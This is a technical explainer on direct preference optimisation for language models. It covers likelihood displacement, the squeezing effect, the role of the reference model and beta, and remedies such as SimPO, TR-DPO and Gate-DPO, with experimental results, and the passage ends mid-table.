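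To test this, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to classify the sentiment of tweets, with the correct label as the chosen response and the wrong one as the rejected response. They varied only the wording around the label. When the response was the single word "Positive" or "Negative", the chosen response became more likely. When the word "sentiment" followed the label, the chosen response became less likely, and its probability fell further when the ending was "sentiment based on my judgement". The cosine between the two gradients was negative for single words, but it was positive when the responses shared an ending and increased with the length of that ending. In a token-by-token comparison, the gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for some of the identical tokens were almost parallel.

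### A similarity score from hidden states

These results suggest that pairs with similar wording should cause the most displacement. Pal and colleagues had proposed this in early 2024, using edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other. In ordinary preference data, however, edit distance turns out to be a poor guide. Razin and colleagues looked for a better measure by asking which quantities drive the chosen log-probability down when training can move every hidden state freely. Their answer, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, is

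CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

where H_w is the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and H_l is the same sum for the rejected response. This is the first-order formula for the chosen response with its sign reversed and with hidden states in place of gradients. CHES and gradient entanglement are therefore closely related explanations. The score leaves out part of the gradient, including the effect of the unembeddings, but it needs only a forward pass over the data.

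To test it, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score, took sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each set. In all the models they tried, sets with higher scores produced larger falls in the chosen log-probability. The highest-scoring sets caused severe displacement, while the lowest-scoring sets made the chosen responses more likely. Ranking the pairs by edit distance, or by the similarity of the two final hidden states, showed no such pattern, and the chosen responses became more likely with almost all of those sets.

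For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden states were positive, so each extra token in the rejected response tends to raise the CHES score. High-scoring pairs often had a rejected response longer than the chosen one. This fits the gradient formula, in which the chosen response's probability can fall only if the rejected response's gradient has the larger norm.

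### Where the lost probability goes

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use the term *squeezing effect* for what happens when training lowers the probability of something already unlikely. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and a gradient step is aimed only at lowering the log-probability of the last. The step lowers that token's logit and raises every other logit in proportion to its token's probability, so the most likely token's logit rises most. Per unit of step size, the log-probabilities change by +0.17, −0.33, −0.44 and −1.52, so only the most likely token becomes more probable. If the same kind of step instead lowers the probability of the 0.70 token, the other three all become more probable.

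In a DPO step on single tokens with independent logits, the chosen token's update cancels these boosts exactly, which is why the chosen token's probability rose in that case. This cancellation happens only when both updates act on the same next-token distribution. Once two responses diverge, their tokens follow different text, so the two updates act on different distributions, and the squeeze on the rejected side can spread to the chosen side through shared parameters.

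Ren looked for the squeeze in language models by tracking one sequence through DPO training. It consisted of the model's most likely token at each position of the chosen response, given the chosen tokens before it, and need not form a sensible sentence. The probability of this sequence kept rising, while the probabilities of the chosen responses and of unseen alternatives declined. Mouiche and Bahi saw the same in Pythia-410M, where the log probability of the most likely outputs rose by 5.9 nats as that of the chosen responses fell by 11.9. Ren links this concentration to a familiar failure in which a model keeps repeating common phrases, as when one of his DPO models repeatedly thanked the user.

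The pair weight should limit the squeeze, because it shrinks once the model separates a pair well. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, argues that the weight often shrinks too little. If the rejected response is already very unlikely, its gradient can still be large and noisy enough to harm training despite a small weight.

### The slope in the rejected probability

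Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, offer a different explanation, based on the shape of the loss. They write it in terms of two probability ratios, x₁ = π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) and x₂ = π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x):

L = −log( x₁^β / (x₁^β + x₂^β) )

The slope of the loss in x₁ is x₂/x₁ times its slope in x₂, ignoring sign. Once training has separated the pair, x₂ is smaller than x₁, so the loss is steeper in the rejected ratio. In the worked example, the log-ratios are −1 and −6, so the loss is about 148 times as steep in x₂ as in x₁. Feng and colleagues conclude that a model trained with DPO learns to avoid bad responses faster than it learns to produce good ones.

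The formula is right, but the asymmetry depends on the choice of coordinates. With log-probabilities as the variables, the two slopes are −βσ(−m) and +βσ(−m), which are equal in size throughout training. Gradient descent changes the network's weights, and the update is the same with either set of variables. The steep slope in x₂ is multiplied by the gradient of x₂, which equals x₂ times g_l, and the small factor x₂ exactly offsets the steepness. This leaves only the difference between g_w and g_l, which depends on the model and the data. Feng and colleagues, whose paper contains no experiments, remark informally that the two terms partly cancel when the responses are similar, which is close to the account in terms of inner products.

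### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

Displacement matters most when developers use DPO for safety. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more of the unsafe requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a judge model classified each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. If only one was a refusal, it became the preferred response. Otherwise, a reward model chose the preferred response.

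DPO lowered Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The models learned to comply more often even though the training data never preferred compliance to refusal. The data also contained no helpfulness goal, which often competes with safety training.

This seems to have happened because both models already refused most requests, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Such a pair resembles the preference for "No" over "Never". The update moves the model in the direction that distinguishes one refusal from the other and lowers the probability of both, which leaves more probability for other responses, including compliant ones. Pairs of one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have lower CHES scores. The refusal rate dropped when Razin and colleagues trained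 only on pairs of two refusals, and also when they trained only on pairs of two non-refusals.

Squeezing also can't fully explain the displacement in this experiment. Ren argues that on-policy pairs, which the model being trained writes, reduce the squeeze because their rejected responses are already fairly likely. The pairs in the refusal experiment came from the models themselves, yet displacement was severe. Avoiding unlikely rejected responses evidently isn't enough to prevent displacement if the two responses are too similar.

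### When a fall is harmless

Even the ideal policy may lower the chosen response's probability, so a fall is not always a failure. In the example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 from the derivation of DPO, the middle response would usually be chosen over the worst one, but the ideal policy lowers its probability from 0.30 to 0.29 because the best response becomes more likely.

Some fall is also to be expected after SFT. Over responses sampled from the reference model, the average log-ratio is

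E[log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ)

which is negative as soon as the policy differs from the reference model. If developers made the reference model by fine-tuning on the chosen responses, those responses will look much like its own samples, so their average log-ratio will tend to fall too. Part of the loss in probability then just undoes what SFT had added. This can't be the whole story, because Razin and colleagues also observed displacement without SFT, and the identity gives no information about which responses gain.

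Razin and colleagues think displacement may often be benign for general instruction following, since many models have improved with DPO. A chosen response of several hundred tokens is one of many ways to write a good answer, and probability that moves to a paraphrase does no harm. The size of the fall also varies a lot between models. When Mouiche and Bahi tested models on Anthropic's dialogues, the log-probability of chosen responses fell by 6.2 nats in Qwen1.5-7B but only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, it rose by 1.1 nats in LLaMA-7B.

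The log-probabilities of the training pairs are therefore a warning sign rather than a measure of quality. To find out whether displacement is harmful, developers have to look at the text the model now writes.

### Rebalancing the two updates

Many remedies change how strongly the loss pushes on each response. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, write the update for a whole family of losses as d_w·g_w − d_l·g_l, where d_w and d_l are positive numbers that depend on the loss. DPO always has d_w = d_l. If the inner product is positive, the chosen response doesn't fall and the rejected one doesn't rise as long as

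⟨g_w, g_l⟩ / ‖g_w‖² ≤ d_w/d_l ≤ ‖g_l‖² / ⟨g_w, g_l⟩

If the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities have squared lengths of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, the ratio must lie between 1.25 and 1.8 for the chosen response to become more likely and the rejected one less likely. DPO's ratio of 1 is too low, so the chosen response becomes less likely. A ratio of 1.5 changes the chosen log-probability by +1 and the rejected one by −1.5. Raising the ratio to 2 makes the changes +3 and +1, so the rejected response becomes more likely too.

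Chen and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. Their method, reward calibration, rescales the two gradients during training to bring the ratio into the band, and they report that it often improves benchmark performance. Yuan and colleagues had suggested a simpler rule that sets the ratio to ‖g_l‖/‖g_w‖, which is 1.5 in the example and always falls inside the band.

**An added likelihood term.** The oldest remedy is to add a supervised training term for the chosen response, −λ log π_θ(y_w|x), to the loss. This increases d_w by λ and leaves d_l unchanged. Because λ stays fixed while the pair weight shrinks, the term's relative influence grows. With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, the ratio d_w/d_l is 2 at a margin of zero and 5.2 at a margin of 2. Late in training, the method is therefore close to plain SFT. Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on Reddit summaries with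 several losses that include such a term, and the chosen responses became steadily more likely under every one. In the refusal experiment, adding the term prevented the drop in refusals.

**DPO-Positive**, which Pal and colleagues proposed alongside their edit-distance explanation, subtracts a penalty from the margin when the chosen response's log-probability falls below its value under the reference model. The penalty is proportional to the drop. In the worked example, the chosen response has lost one nat, so a penalty coefficient of 0.1 lowers the margin from 0.5 to 0.4. While the penalty is active, d_w/d_l is 2 at these settings, and it returns to 1 once the chosen response has recovered. In the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, this method too made the chosen responses more likely. But the fixed ratio can still lie outside the band for a given pair, and the penalty doesn't prevent the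 rejected response from becoming more likely.

**A weaker push on the rejected response** also raises the ratio. DPO-Shift (Yang et al., 2025) multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a coefficient that is the same for all pairs at a given step. Gate-DPO (Mouiche and Bahi) adjusts the coefficient for each pair. It computes either the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities or their 10th percentile. If this value is below a threshold, meaning the rejected response is already unlikely, the method reduces the push against it. With the default settings, the mean version can reduce the coefficient to 0.7%, while the percentile version never goes below 44%.

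Mouiche and Bahi compared these methods on Pythia-410M and Anthropic's dialogues. The table shows changes in nats relative to the SFT model.

| Method | Gap | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO, mean | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| Gate-DPO, 10th percentile | +8.9 | +1.3 | −3.9 |

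DPO-Shift barely helped here, although the result covers only one setting of its coefficient. Cal-DPO, a 2024 method that pulls implicit rewards towards fixed targets, did almost as well as Gate-DPO. All the methods that kept the probability of the chosen responses from collapsing lost about 40% of the gap. Gate-DPO also made the chosen responses more likely in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets.

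It is less clear whether this improves the text. The gated versions beat the ungated ones in all 32 comparisons scored by two GPT models, with win rates from 52% to 69%. But each comparison used only 30 prompts, which would give a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and Mouiche and Bahi leave standard benchmarks and human judgments to future work. Wang and colleagues suggest that the push against rejected responses may be part of the reason DPO generalises better than SFT, so weakening it may make the model generalise less well.

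### Changing the data or the starting point

Other remedies keep the DPO loss and change the training data. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores. DPO on these pairs raised refusal rates more than DPO on all the data with an added likelihood term. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. Discarding at least 85% of the data is practical when the model generates its own pairs, but much less so when people have labeled them. Training on a separate set of human-labeled responses from various models also avoided displacement, so a developer who can collect clearly different responses may not need a filter.

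Before DPO, Ren fine-tunes the model on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones. The rejected responses are then no longer unlikely when DPO starts lowering their probability, which should reduce squeezing. He uses ChatGPT and Claude to compare the resulting models with models that had gone through the usual SFT.

| Epochs of DPO | Win rate, ChatGPT as judge | Win rate, Claude as judge |
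|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The extra training made the model slightly worse at first, as expected from imitating rejected responses, but better after DPO. Both versions still produced some degenerate text. In tests by Mouiche and Bahi, however, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 12.2 nats with the same procedure, no better than with ordinary DPO. The procedure did reduce the damage to unrelated responses from 27.6 nats to 20.3. Ren also warns against using it when the rejected responses are harmful, since DPO may not fully undo what the model learned from them.

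### Replacing the KL divergence

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, look for the cause in the objective from which DPO starts. They prove that the same loss also follows from a second objective, in which the penalty for leaving the reference model covers only the responses in the dataset. Under that objective, moving probability to unseen responses costs nothing. Suppose that some unseen response has a reward r_max at least as high as any in the data. The best policy then gives each response in the dataset the probability

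π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) − r_max)/β − 1)

which is at most 1/e, or 37%, of its original probability. The differences between log-ratios are the same as under the ordinary RLHF objective, so the DPO loss can't distinguish the two solutions.

The figure of 1/e comes from the KL divergence. This is one of the f-divergences, which measure the difference between two distributions as the sum of π_ref · f(π/π_ref) over all responses. For the KL divergence, f(t) = t log t, which is lowest at t = 1/e. For other suitable functions, the upper limit on a response's probability ratio is also the point where f is lowest. If that point is 1 or higher, the theory no longer implies that the responses in the dataset must become less likely. Pipano and colleagues prove only that this condition is necessary, so a loss that meets it may still cause displacement.

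Pipano and colleagues base their own loss, SquaredPO, on f(t) = (log t)²/2, which has its minimum at t = 1. SquaredPO divides each log-ratio in the DPO loss by the probability ratio, so a response that has fallen to 37% of its original probability gets an effective β 2.7 times as large. They expect this to counteract further falls.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four epochs with each loss, and GPT-4 compared the results with the original model.

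| Epochs | SquaredPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO still lowered the probability of chosen responses, but by much less than DPO. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.6% kept losing it in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. After one epoch, DPO scored slightly higher than SquaredPO on general chat benchmarks.

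SquaredPO may be this stable partly because the model soon stops learning from each pair. At the β of 0.01 used for both methods, a rejected response whose log-probability has fallen by five nats has an implicit reward of −7.4 under SquaredPO and −0.05 under DPO. If the chosen response's probability hasn't changed, the pair weight is then below 0.001 for SquaredPO and still 0.49 for DPO. The win rates are consistent with this explanation. SquaredPO avoided DPO's decline, but after four epochs its summaries were hardly better than the starting model's.

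## What the reference model does

A reference model assigns a probability to every possible response, but the DPO loss uses only one number from it per pair. Regrouping the terms of the margin shows which one:

m = β · (d + c)

d = log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x)

c = log π_ref(y_l|x) − log π_ref(y_w|x)

Here d is the policy's log-probability for the chosen response minus its log-probability for the rejected one, in nats, and c is the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response minus its log-probability for the chosen one. Only d changes during training, so software can calculate c once and store it. In the worked example, the reference model's log-probabilities are −42 for the chosen response and −40 for the rejected one, so c is 2. If they were −142 and −140, c would still be 2 and the loss and gradient would be the same, although both responses would be far less likely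 under the reference model.

The number c makes the margin zero when the policy's preference matches the reference model's, and any movement from there towards the chosen response lowers the loss. If the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, every pair starts with a margin of zero and a weight of 1/2. Without c, at β = 0.1, a pair in which the model already favors the chosen response by 50 nats would start with a weight of 0.007, and one in which it favors the rejected response by 50 nats would start at 0.993. Preferences of this size often reflect only length or wording, and the reference model keeps them from affecting the weights in the first update.

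### When the policy ranks a pair correctly

The policy gives the chosen response the higher raw probability only if d is positive, which means that the margin must exceed βc. The loss falls as the margin grows, so the condition is

loss < −log σ(βc)

Chen and colleagues prove this and also work out what a perfectly trained policy would do. If a share a of annotators prefers the chosen response, and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the ideal policy satisfies

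π*(y_w|x) / π*(y_l|x) = [π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] · (a / (1 − a))^{1/β}

This ratio is above 1 only if a is greater than σ(βc). The table gives both thresholds at β = 0.1.

| c, in nats | Loss must be below | Pair weight at that point | Agreement must be above |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 2.127 | 0.88 | 12% |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.598 | 0.45 | 55% |
| 20 | 0.127 | 0.12 | 88% |
| 60 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 99.8% |

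A c of 20 nats is not unusual. It occurs when both responses average −0.5 nats per token and the chosen one is 40 tokens longer. The loss on that pair then has to fall from 0.693 to 0.127 before the policy makes the chosen response more likely than the rejected one, and by that point the pair's weight has shrunk to about a quarter of its initial value. If only 80% of annotators prefer the chosen response, the policy that minimizes the expected loss still makes the rejected one more likely.

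IPO can leave a pair in the wrong order even at zero loss. For example, if the target for Δ is 10 nats and c is 20 nats, the loss is zero when the policy still favors the rejected response by 10 nats.

### How often training changes a ranking

Chen and colleagues also measured low raw accuracies in models trained with RLHF. On a dataset with several annotators per pair, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT scored 40%, close to the 42% of the two DPO models. After a correction for length, they scored 53% and 54%. Depending on the model and the correction, measured accuracy was 19 to 59 percentage points below the median for an ideal policy.

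To see how the gap arises, they trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogues, with three random seeds each, and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, the loss fell steadily and the margins grew. But by the time the validation loss reached its minimum, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had misranked. It had mostly widened the margins of pairs that were already correct. Rankings improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

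More supervised training on the chosen responses doesn't solve this. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned several models this way and found little change in ranking accuracy. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small model, on only the chosen responses from Anthropic's dialogues, and found that the rejected responses became more likely too. If both log-probabilities rise together, c hardly changes.

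These accuracies are a poor guide to the text a model generates, and Chen and colleagues don't recommend them as a measure of quality. In one experiment, they multiplied c by a factor between 0 and 2, trained Pythia-2.8B at nine settings, and had GPT-4 judge 500 responses from each model. A smaller factor makes wrong rankings easier to correct. Better rankings went with higher win rates near the starting point and lower ones further away, as they did over the course of ordinary training. The relationship may reverse at a different point elsewhere, since the experiment used only one dataset and took its prompts from the training data.

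### Choosing a reference

Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the SFT model that generated the pairs as the reference. This model is often unavailable for public datasets, as it was for Anthropic's dialogues. In that case, they fine-tune a model on the chosen responses and use it as both the reference and the starting policy. This brings the reference closer to the distribution that the pairs came from, but the match is imperfect because the fine-tuning leaves out the rejected responses.

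The loss treats c, the difference between the reference model's log-probabilities for the two responses, as the correct zero point. This works best when the reference model wrote the pairs, since c then compares responses it was likely to produce. If an unfamiliar model wrote them, a few unusual phrases or a different layout can change c by tens of nats, which shifts the policy's baseline by the same amount. Such pairs also contain little information about the responses the policy is likely to write.

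If the policy starts from a different model than the reference, the margins are not zero at the start of training. Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy initially gives two responses equal probability. If the reference favors the chosen response by 30 nats, the pair has a margin of −3 and a weight of 0.95. If it favors the rejected response by 30 nats, the margin is 3 and the weight is 0.05. Training therefore concentrates on pairs where the reference favors the chosen response more strongly than the policy does.

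### How closely the policy should stay to the reference

In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) varied β while using the starting model as the reference. They trained the 7-billion-parameter SFT models behind Zephyr and Tülu 2 on 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. They evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's responses to about 800 prompts with responses from GPT-4. The scores are win rates in percent, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers.

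| β | Zephyr SFT: score | Zephyr SFT: raw ranking | Tülu 2 SFT: score | Tülu 2 SFT: raw ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no DPO | 7.6 | 43.5% | 8.5 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 49.5% | 9.4 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 51.3% | 10.0 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 54.4% | 10.5 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 60.5% | 7.9 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | 70.4% | degenerate text | 68.0% |

The developers of Zephyr and Tülu 2 had both used a β of 0.1. Smaller values worked better, but only down to a point. Tülu 2 went from its best score to producing unusable text when β fell by a factor of four. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model also did best at 0.02. Some differences are too small to interpret. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) reports a standard deviation of about 0.8 points for most of its scores on this benchmark, so the results for Zephyr at 0.02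 and 0.01 are effectively equal.

The ranking accuracies follow the pattern that the threshold predicts. For a pair with a c of 20, the policy needs a loss below 0.127 at β = 0.1 but only below 0.598 at β = 0.01. Liu and colleagues say that β and ranking accuracy are positively correlated, but the correlation in their numbers is negative. The accuracy of the implicit reward barely depended on β, staying between 72% and 78%. The Tülu model in the last row had the best rankings of its series even though its output was degenerate, which is a good reason not to treat raw ranking accuracy as a measure of text quality.

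Liu and colleagues compared next-token probabilities before and after DPO to see how a weak constraint (a small β) affects the model. Most tokens changed modestly, but a small group changed enormously, and the group was larger at smaller β. Among the common tokens, the end-of-sequence token, which stops the response, lost the most probability, so models with a small β wrote longer answers. A penalty on whole responses evidently does not prevent extreme changes to individual tokens.

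### Training the same loss without a reference

Liu and colleagues also removed the reference model and left the rest of the loss alone:

L = −log σ(β log π_θ(y_w|x) − β log π_θ(y_l|x))

This is DPO with c set to zero for every pair. They prove that it corresponds to an RLHF objective with a bonus for entropy, or randomness, in place of the KL penalty. A third version keeps a reference but divides by the SFT model's probability of the response without the prompt, so the reward measures how much the prompt raises the response's probability. They trained the Zephyr SFT model with each loss and report the best β.

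| Loss | Best β | Score | Raw ranking | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 7.6 | 43.5% | 205 |
| DPO | 0.01 | 16.3 | 60.5% | 359 |
| No reference | 100 | 12.8 | 69.7% | 745 |
| Reference without the prompt | 0.01 | 13.6 | 60.2% | 389 |

The model trained without a reference still beat its starting point by five points, so a reference is not strictly necessary. But its answers were worse than the DPO model's and twice as long. It also assigned more extreme probabilities to the end-of-sequence token, while distinguishing less between the ends of chosen and rejected responses.

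The best β of 100 is surprisingly large compared with 0.01. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger entropy bonus prevents degeneration. The pair weight gives a more concrete explanation. At β = 100, a raw preference of 0.05 nats for the chosen response produces a margin of 5 and a weight of 0.007. A pair therefore has little effect on training almost as soon as the model ranks it correctly, which limits how far the model can move.

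### A stronger model as the reference

The reference model doesn't have to be the starting model. Liu and colleagues tried two better models as the reference, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 (which scores 20.6 on AlpacaEval 2) and Llama-3-70B-Instruct (34.4). The table shows the best result over all values of β.

| Starting model | Itself as reference | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
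| Zephyr SFT | 16.3 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| Tülu 2 SFT | 10.5 | 7.9 | 11.2 |

Zephyr's SFT model gained four points with the Mistral reference. With the same reference, Tülu 2 ended below its starting score, and its text degenerated at every β of 0.1 or less. Liu and colleagues think the reference has to be compatible with the model being trained. They point out that Zephyr comes from the Mistral family and Tülu 2 from Llama 2. Two starting models and two references are too few to establish this, especially as Tülu 2 gained only 0.7 points with the Llama 3 reference. That gain does show that the reference can use a different tokenizer. This works because the loss uses only the total log-probability of each response.

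In both successful combinations the best β was 1, far above the 0.01 or 0.02 that worked with the starting model as the reference. At β = 1, a pair's weight is almost zero once the policy favors the chosen response a few nats more than the reference does. A policy that starts as a copy of the reference would therefore hardly move, but one that starts far from it has to close that gap before the weights shrink. Training may then consist mostly of copying the stronger model's relative preferences. The best Zephyr result, 20.3, is just below the 20.6 of the Mistral model that served as its reference, so a developer who has that Mistral model could use it instead.

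Using a DPO-trained model as the reference helped very little. Liu and colleagues used their best Zephyr checkpoint, which scored 16.2, as the reference and trained the original SFT model again. The best result was 16.8, again at β = 1.

### Updating the reference during training

Refreshing the reference returns the pair weights to 1/2, and it raised DPO's accuracy in mathematics in the experiment by Xu and colleagues. Gorbatovski and colleagues had proposed the idea in 2024 as Trust Region DPO (TR-DPO) to address overoptimisation, in which a model's text gets worse as the model moves away from the reference. They observe that the curvature of the loss vanishes as margins grow, and suspect that if a policy has started to lower the probability of chosen responses, the decline is then hard to reverse.

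TR-DPO has two versions. The hard version replaces the reference with a copy of the policy every τ steps. The soft version mixes the weights of the two models after every step:

new reference = α · policy + (1 − α) · old reference

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared both with ordinary DPO on Pythia models, using α = 0.6 and τ = 512. GPT-4 judged 500 pairs of responses in each setting. The table gives TR-DPO's win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points.

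| Model | Dialogue, soft | Dialogue, hard | Summaries, soft | Summaries, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | +10.0 | +3.0 | +4.6 | +5.4 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −5.6 | +2.2 | −7.8 | +8.4 |
| Pythia-12B | +4.0 | +5.2 | −1.2 | −3.6 |

With 500 comparisons, a lead of less than about 8 points could easily be chance. Gorbatovski and colleagues do report that their chosen settings pass a significance test on the smallest model, but they had picked α and τ on that same model. The hard version won five of the six comparisons and the soft version only three.

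The gains with Llama 3 8B look much larger. Starting from an SFT model, DPO scored 18.2 on AlpacaEval 2, while soft and hard TR-DPO scored 27.3 and 27.7. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 technical prompts, DPO scored 15.9, while soft and hard TR-DPO scored 21.3 and 20.2. But Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO scores from an earlier paper instead of rerunning that baseline. Their SFT model scored 8.5 on AlpacaEval 2 and the earlier paper's scored 6.2, so the starting models weren't equally strong. In a second comparison, which started from a finished chat model, TR-DPO improved on DPO by only about three points on AlpacaEval 2. There each preference pair was the best and worst of eight responses for TR-DPO, but of five for DPO.

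Better evidence comes from runs on Pythia-2.8B that varied β for both methods. At small KL divergences from the original SFT model, the two methods produced text of similar quality. At larger divergences, DPO's quality fell while TR-DPO's held up, and TR-DPO reached a higher peak. Lowering β in ordinary DPO did not have the same effect. GPT-4 scored the quality on 150 provocative prompts, so this result too depends on an automatic judge.

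The soft version also suggests that DPO does not always need a shrinking pair weight, at least over a run of ordinary length. With α = 0.6 and an update after every step, the reference trails the policy by only about two-thirds of a step, if the steps are of similar size. Margins therefore stay near zero and weights near 1/2 for the entire run. This is close to the constant-weight baseline that produced meaningless text in 2023, yet the soft version gave usable and sometimes better models.

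*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which covers TR-DPO's implementation in the TRL library, describes a version that mixes the two models only once every set number of steps, so margins have time to grow in between. With a fixed reference, training slows because the pair weight shrinks. The book instead attributes the problem to a KL penalty that grows until it dominates the loss, but the DPO loss has no separate penalty term.

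### Losses without a reference

**SimPO**, which Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, introduced, replaces the log-ratio with the average log-probability per token and requires a minimum lead γ:

L = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ )

Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response. DPO adds a different offset, βc, to each pair's margin, while SimPO subtracts the same γ from all of them. Dividing by length accounts for the part of c that comes from a difference in length. Suppose a chosen response has 200 tokens at −0.5 nats each and a rejected one has 100 tokens at −0.6. The rejected response is 40 nats more likely in total, but the chosen one is 0.1 nats more likely per token. With β = 2 and γ = 1, values in the range that Meng and colleagues recommend, SimPO's margin is −0.8 and the weight is 0.69.

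The argument for this reward is that it matches how the model generates text, which involves no reference model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) credits SimPO with making the reward ranking agree with the likelihood ranking at generation, which DPO often fails to do. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. But SimPO's match is only approximate. Ordinary sampling uses unnormalised probabilities, and Chen and colleagues note that it is unclear how to sample from length-normalised ones.

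**ORPO**, the method of Hong and colleagues, removes the separate SFT stage as well. It trains on the chosen responses in the ordinary supervised way and adds a preference term with a small coefficient λ:

L = L_SFT − λ log σ( log(odds_w / odds_l) ), with odds = P/(1 − P)

P is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. In the example above, P is 0.61 for the chosen response and 0.55 for the rejected one, and the preference term before scaling is 0.58. Hong and colleagues used a λ of 0.1 for Mistral 7B, and with that value this term adds 0.06 to a supervised loss of 0.5. The supervised term replaces the reference model in keeping the policy close to sensible text.

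Meng and colleagues compared the methods on Mistral 7B, starting from either an SFT model or a finished chat model that had generated its own pairs.

| Method | SFT start: AlpacaEval 2 | SFT start: Arena-Hard | Chat start: AlpacaEval 2 | Chat start: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 8.4 | 1.3 | 17.1 | 12.6 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 10.4 | 26.8 | 16.3 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 7.0 | 24.5 | 20.8 |
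| SimPO | 21.5 | 16.6 | 32.1 | 21.0 |

SimPO had the best score in every column. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to 80 questions on a scale of 1 to 10, all three methods scored within 0.1 points of each other. DPO's score with the SFT start is slightly below the 16.3 that Liu and colleagues reached in a similar setting by tuning β. With that tuning, DPO scored higher than ORPO, which scored 14.7, but still lower than SimPO.

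Hong and colleagues had reported the opposite order for ORPO and DPO. Their ORPO-trained Mistral model scored 11.3% on AlpacaEval 2 without length correction, against 11.0% for Zephyr-β, a difference well within the error of about one point. A second version trained on cleaned data scored 12.2%. Their own DPO run on Llama 2 produced text that they couldn't evaluate, but Tülu 2, also built on Llama 2, improved with DPO at several values of β, so their DPO baseline was probably poorly tuned.

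Removing the reference model also removes the explicit limit on how far the policy can move. Meng and colleagues nevertheless measured a low KL divergence from the starting model with SimPO. They attribute this to small learning rates, varied preference data and the tendency of language models to learn new things without forgetting old ones. The result may not hold in other settings, since SimPO moved the policy much further from the starting model than DPO did in experiments by Xu and colleagues.

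## What beta does

β sets the scale on which DPO measures the policy's change from the reference model. Inside the logistic function, β multiplies the log-ratio gap Δ, so it determines how many nats the policy must move to express a given preference. By the chain rule, β also multiplies the gradient, which changes the size of the training steps. A large β therefore keeps the optimum close to the reference model but, under plain gradient descent, makes the first steps towards that optimum larger. Explanations that mention only one of these effects can contradict each other.

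### Distance and speed

Modeling a preference of 95% requires a margin of log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, so Δ must reach 2.94/β. At the start of training, the slope of the loss with respect to Δ has magnitude β/2. The table shows both quantities and two calculations of how far a run of fixed length gets.

| β | Δ for a 95% preference | Initial slope | Δ after a fixed run, plain gradient descent | Δ after a fixed run, factor β removed from the gradient |
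|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 294 nats | 0.005 | 4.9 nats | 44 nats |
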